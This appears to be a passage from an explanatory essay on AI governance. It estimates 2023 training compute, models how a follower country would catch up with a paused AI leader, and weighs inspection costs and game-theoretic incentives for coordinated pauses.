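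### Training runs in 2023

Of the main language models announced in the rest of 2023, only Google's Gemini Ultra clearly used more training compute than GPT-4. The estimates below, except the one for Llama 2, come from Epoch AI and a public spreadsheet, *Compute-intensive models*.

| Model | Developer | Announced in 2023 | Training compute (operations) | Share of GPT-4's | Would the pause have stopped it? |
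|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 100% | No, it set the ceiling |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 10 May | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | No |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 18% | No |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 18 July | 8.4 × 10²³ | 4% | No |
| Ernie 4.0 | Baidu | 17 October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok-1 | xAI | November | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 14% | No |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 22 November | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 48% | Probably not |
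| Gemini Ultra | Google | 6 December | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 238% | Yes, if Google trained it before 22 September |

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can estimate the compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The PaLM 2 estimate applies the same rule to the figures that CNBC reported.

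OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, so Epoch made a rough estimate of its training compute from the chips OpenAI probably used and how long it ran them. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% range of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the true figure were at the bottom of that range, FLI's limit would also have covered Inflection-2. The estimate for Gemini Ultra is above the top of the range, but it is also uncertain because Epoch inferred it partly from the model's test scores.

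Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch checked the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is only about 5% above GPT-4, so the method can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo used more compute.

The method did worse with DeepSeek-V2, estimating more than four times the compute DeepSeek had used. V2 was so efficient that DeepSeek could have caught up with a paused OpenAI without coming near FLI's limit. The size of a training run is therefore a poor guide to who could have caught up, even though it shows who could have broken the pause.

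### Why a follower slows down

Suppose the leader stops when the follower is some distance *G* behind on a scale of capability. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, *a*. Diffusion from the leader closes a fixed fraction of whatever gap remains, *δ*. The follower's speed is then *a* + *δG*, which falls as the gap shrinks because there is less left to copy. It catches up after

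*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In an invented example, the follower is 40 points behind, gains 1 point a month from its own research, and closes 10% of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. It starts out gaining 5 points a month, 4 of them from diffusion. The formula gives a catch-up time of 10 × ln 5, or about 16 months, compared with 8 months at the starting speed, because diffusion adds less as the gap narrows.

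| Months since the leader stopped | Gap in points | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

After six months, 44% of the gap remains. If the follower had kept up its initial speed, only 25% would.

China's progress towards GPT-4 followed a similar curve. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese model with a score was 40 points behind GPT-4 in June 2023 and 8 or 9 points behind in early November. Closing the remaining gap took another six months. Start-ups such as Baichuan began with small models and quickly trained larger ones, which would also produce fast early gains, so diffusion may not explain the curve.

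The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of how much the follower relies on the leader. If the follower in the example had made all 5 points a month through its own research, it would have caught up in 8 months. Toner, Xiao and Ding describe Chinese developers as relying on the leaders' advances, which implies a long catch-up time, but nobody has measured the share of these developers' progress that came from diffusion.

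### A follower six months behind

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses this formula in a model of a future race between two countries. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a pause, the leader finishes the race in 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months during the race. Better AI also speeds up research, so by the end the same chips produce progress ten times as fast as at the start.

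In Gan's model, the follower begins six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find how much the follower must be learning from the leader for both numbers to hold. The result was 81% of the follower's initial progress. Because the 12 months is an input, the model cannot confirm that a follower six months behind would take a year to catch a leader that stops, but it can be used to estimate how much diffusion that would require.

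Gan also varied the follower's dependence on the leader while keeping it six months behind.

| Follower six months behind | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if the leader stops now | After both have paused for 12 months | After both have paused for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Less dependent on the leader | 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
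| Keeps pace by its own research alone | 0% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Own research alone, with the leader's computing power | 0% | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The last follower is six months behind the leader but catches up in less time than that, because it has as many chips as the leader has now. The leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress six months earlier.

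None of these figures is an estimate for 2023. Gan assumes that AI does much of the research, but OpenAI's researchers could not hand their work to GPT-4. The main case also gives the follower very little computing power, so its own research moves only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's chips. A Chinese laboratory today may be closer to the middle rows of the table, but Gan did not try to place any real company in it.

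### Overtaking

Once the follower catches up, diffusion ends because it has no one ahead to copy. In the invented example, the follower catches up after 16 months and then advances at only 1 point a month. If the leader stays paused for two years, the follower ends up nearly 8 points ahead. If the leader then resumes at its old 5 points a month, it gains 4 points a month on the follower and retakes the lead in about two months.

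A follower that gained the same 5 points a month through its own research would have been 80 points ahead after two years, and a leader resuming at its old speed would not close that gap. Critics of the pause who expected China to pull ahead permanently were therefore assuming that its developers could progress rapidly on their own.

A leader that slows down without stopping is even harder to overtake. In the example, it stays ahead as long as it makes at least 1 point a month, a fifth of its old speed. Dario Amodei's plan to slow down within the American lead would also use up less of that lead than simple subtraction suggests. If the follower kept moving at full speed, a year of work at half speed would use up six months of an eight-month lead, leaving 10 of the original 40 points. If diffusion fades as the gap narrows, about 22 points remain.

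In Gan's main case, a leader that devotes a little under 1% of its computing power to capability research stays ahead. Even if it stops for three years while the follower continues, it still builds AI that surpasses human scientists first. Gan acknowledges that the follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before the leader recovers. A country might do this with a model that is much better at hacking, for instance. Such a temporary lead is closer to what Senator Rounds feared in 2023, a disadvantage lasting six months to a year, than to a permanent loss of leadership.

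### Chips that build up while both sides wait

In a coordinated pause, the gap between the two countries stays the same, but they can keep buying chips. A country that cheats after a year of waiting therefore has more computing power than one that cheats on the first day. In Gan's main case, a secret project launched at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, while one launched two years later needs less than six.

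The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to find a secret training run. If finding one took them ten months, they would be quick enough at the beginning of the pause but too late a year into it. An agreement that lasts several years would need either faster inspections over time or a limit on how many chips each side buys.

Gan also calculates when such an agreement would stop being worth its cost. In the example, a country values the agreement at 2.5, cheating without being caught in time at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. A cheat that inspectors catch in time ends up in the race. To make cheating unattractive, inspectors need about a 32% chance of catching it before it succeeds:

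0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

As the available time shrinks, keeping that 32% chance requires more inspections. After 18.9 months, their total burden exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains by avoiding a race, so neither will accept them. Halving the burden of each inspection keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also do equal amounts of safety research and let each other check it, the agreement becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

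These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and says no evidence supports. They are useful mainly for showing that cheaper inspections would matter a great deal. A low chance of detection can deter a government that weighs risks against gains, but cheating would still have a 68% chance of success, which a country worried about its survival might not accept.

FLI's six-month pause would have been short enough to avoid most of this difficulty. In the main case, a cheat needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, so the pause would end first, even if nobody detected the cheating. A cheat with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, leaving it more than a month to pull ahead.

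### Faster progress after a pause

Chips and ideas that build up during a pause can also speed up progress once it ends. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading models has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, or roughly doubled every six months. If OpenAI's ability to train models had grown at that rate during FLI's six-month pause, its first large run afterward could have used about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice as many as it could have used before the pause and almost as many as Gemini Ultra used.

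This objection is serious under Gan's assumptions. If the leader pauses for the first six months of what would have been an 18-month race, it finishes after about 20.4 months. That is only 2.4 months later, because the leader makes up the rest of the lost time by working with more chips.

But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the developers do. That is reasonable for a short pause, since companies plan data centres well in advance, but less so for a long one, because investors may not keep paying for chips that cannot be used to train better models. Laboratories could still use the chips to serve customers, but demand for existing models might not justify buying as many.

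Improvements in training methods during a pause are harder to count than chips. FLI would have allowed small experiments, so researchers could have tested better methods and saved them for the first large run after the pause. They could also have used many of those methods immediately in models below the limit, which would have left fewer improvements to arrive all at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open questions how much algorithmic progress depends on having compute for experiments, and whether blocking access to compute would make researchers find better algorithms faster.

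A delay of 2.4 months could still be valuable if developers used all six months of the pause to make the next models safer. In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 71% if the leader pauses for a year and gives its spare computing power to customers, and to 29% if it uses that power for safety research instead. The answer to Sankar's question about what would be different after a pause therefore matters more than the length of the delay.

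The large reduction depends on the generous assumption that whichever country finishes first also removes the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's project remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race and still 94% with the year of safety research. That is a strong reason to seek a coordinated pause, even for someone confident that the United States would keep its lead.

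The objection about accumulated chips also conflicts with the replaceability objection. If a laboratory comes back from a pause with twice the computing power and a stock of new ideas, it has a good chance of retaking the lead. A critic can still make both arguments by predicting both a sudden jump in capability and a new leader, but a new leader is less likely if the jump is large.

### When a country would pause for its own sake

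Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. The New Indian Express used their model of a leader and a laggard to criticise Amodei's plan. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its seven authors is FLI's Anthony Aguirre.

Each country chooses to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and, in the harshest version of the game, losing safely is worth 0. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which reduces each country's payoff by *C*. A country that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win.

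The table uses the paper's formulas to show how large *C* must be before a country pauses. It compares two evenly matched countries with a pair in which the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice.

| | Evenly matched | Strong leader | Its laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other country pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Pauses even if the other country races | 8.9 | 1.0 | 16.8 |

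Evenly matched countries that put the cost between 1.6 and 8.9 are in an assurance game, where trust is enough for both to pause. Both race if they put it below 1.6. If one country has a strong lead and the cost is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard carries on, as FLI's critics feared. The leader still prefers this to racing, although pausing cuts its chance of winning from 90% to 67%. The laggard also stops if the cost is above 3.7.

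This shows that a selfish government could prefer to stop, which helps answer the claim that countries must always race. It supports FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence more than it supports FLI's 2023 letter, because Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of researchers about AI far more advanced than GPT-4's immediate successors. With a 1% risk, evenly matched countries would agree to pause only if they put the harm at about 3.8 or more.

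The model also treats a pause as a single decision with no length. The leader's chance of winning falls by the same amount whether it stops for a month or five years, so the model cannot show how long a government could safely wait.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control over AI as more harmful. They cite statements by researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have created. These show growing concern, but creating an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than stopping its leading companies. President Trump's promise never to "stifle" AI suggests that he rates the harm far below the level at which the United States would pause.

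Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They argue that whether the US could pause first depends on the size of its lead. If the lead is large enough, the US government could begin with a pause at home, which would give it time to negotiate with others and show that it took the danger seriously. If the lead is small or has disappeared, China would have to join from the start. In either case, they doubt that a halt by the US alone would last long.

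A lead is large, in this sense, if it lasts longer than the negotiations. In Gan's cases, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 to 12 months. The two governments would need a signed agreement and working inspections by then. The American government estimated from its own tests that the lead was about six months in 2026. Arms control talks often take years, so an American pause today would probably need China's participation from the beginning or very soon after.

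The United States could gain some time by making its laboratories harder to copy. In Gan's main case, halving diffusion gives a paused leader almost three more months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, gives it little more than one month. But Barnett and Scher judge that AI companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. If China stole the best American model during a pause, it would catch up at once. A government that planned to stop first and negotiate later would need to secure its laboratories before announcing the pause.
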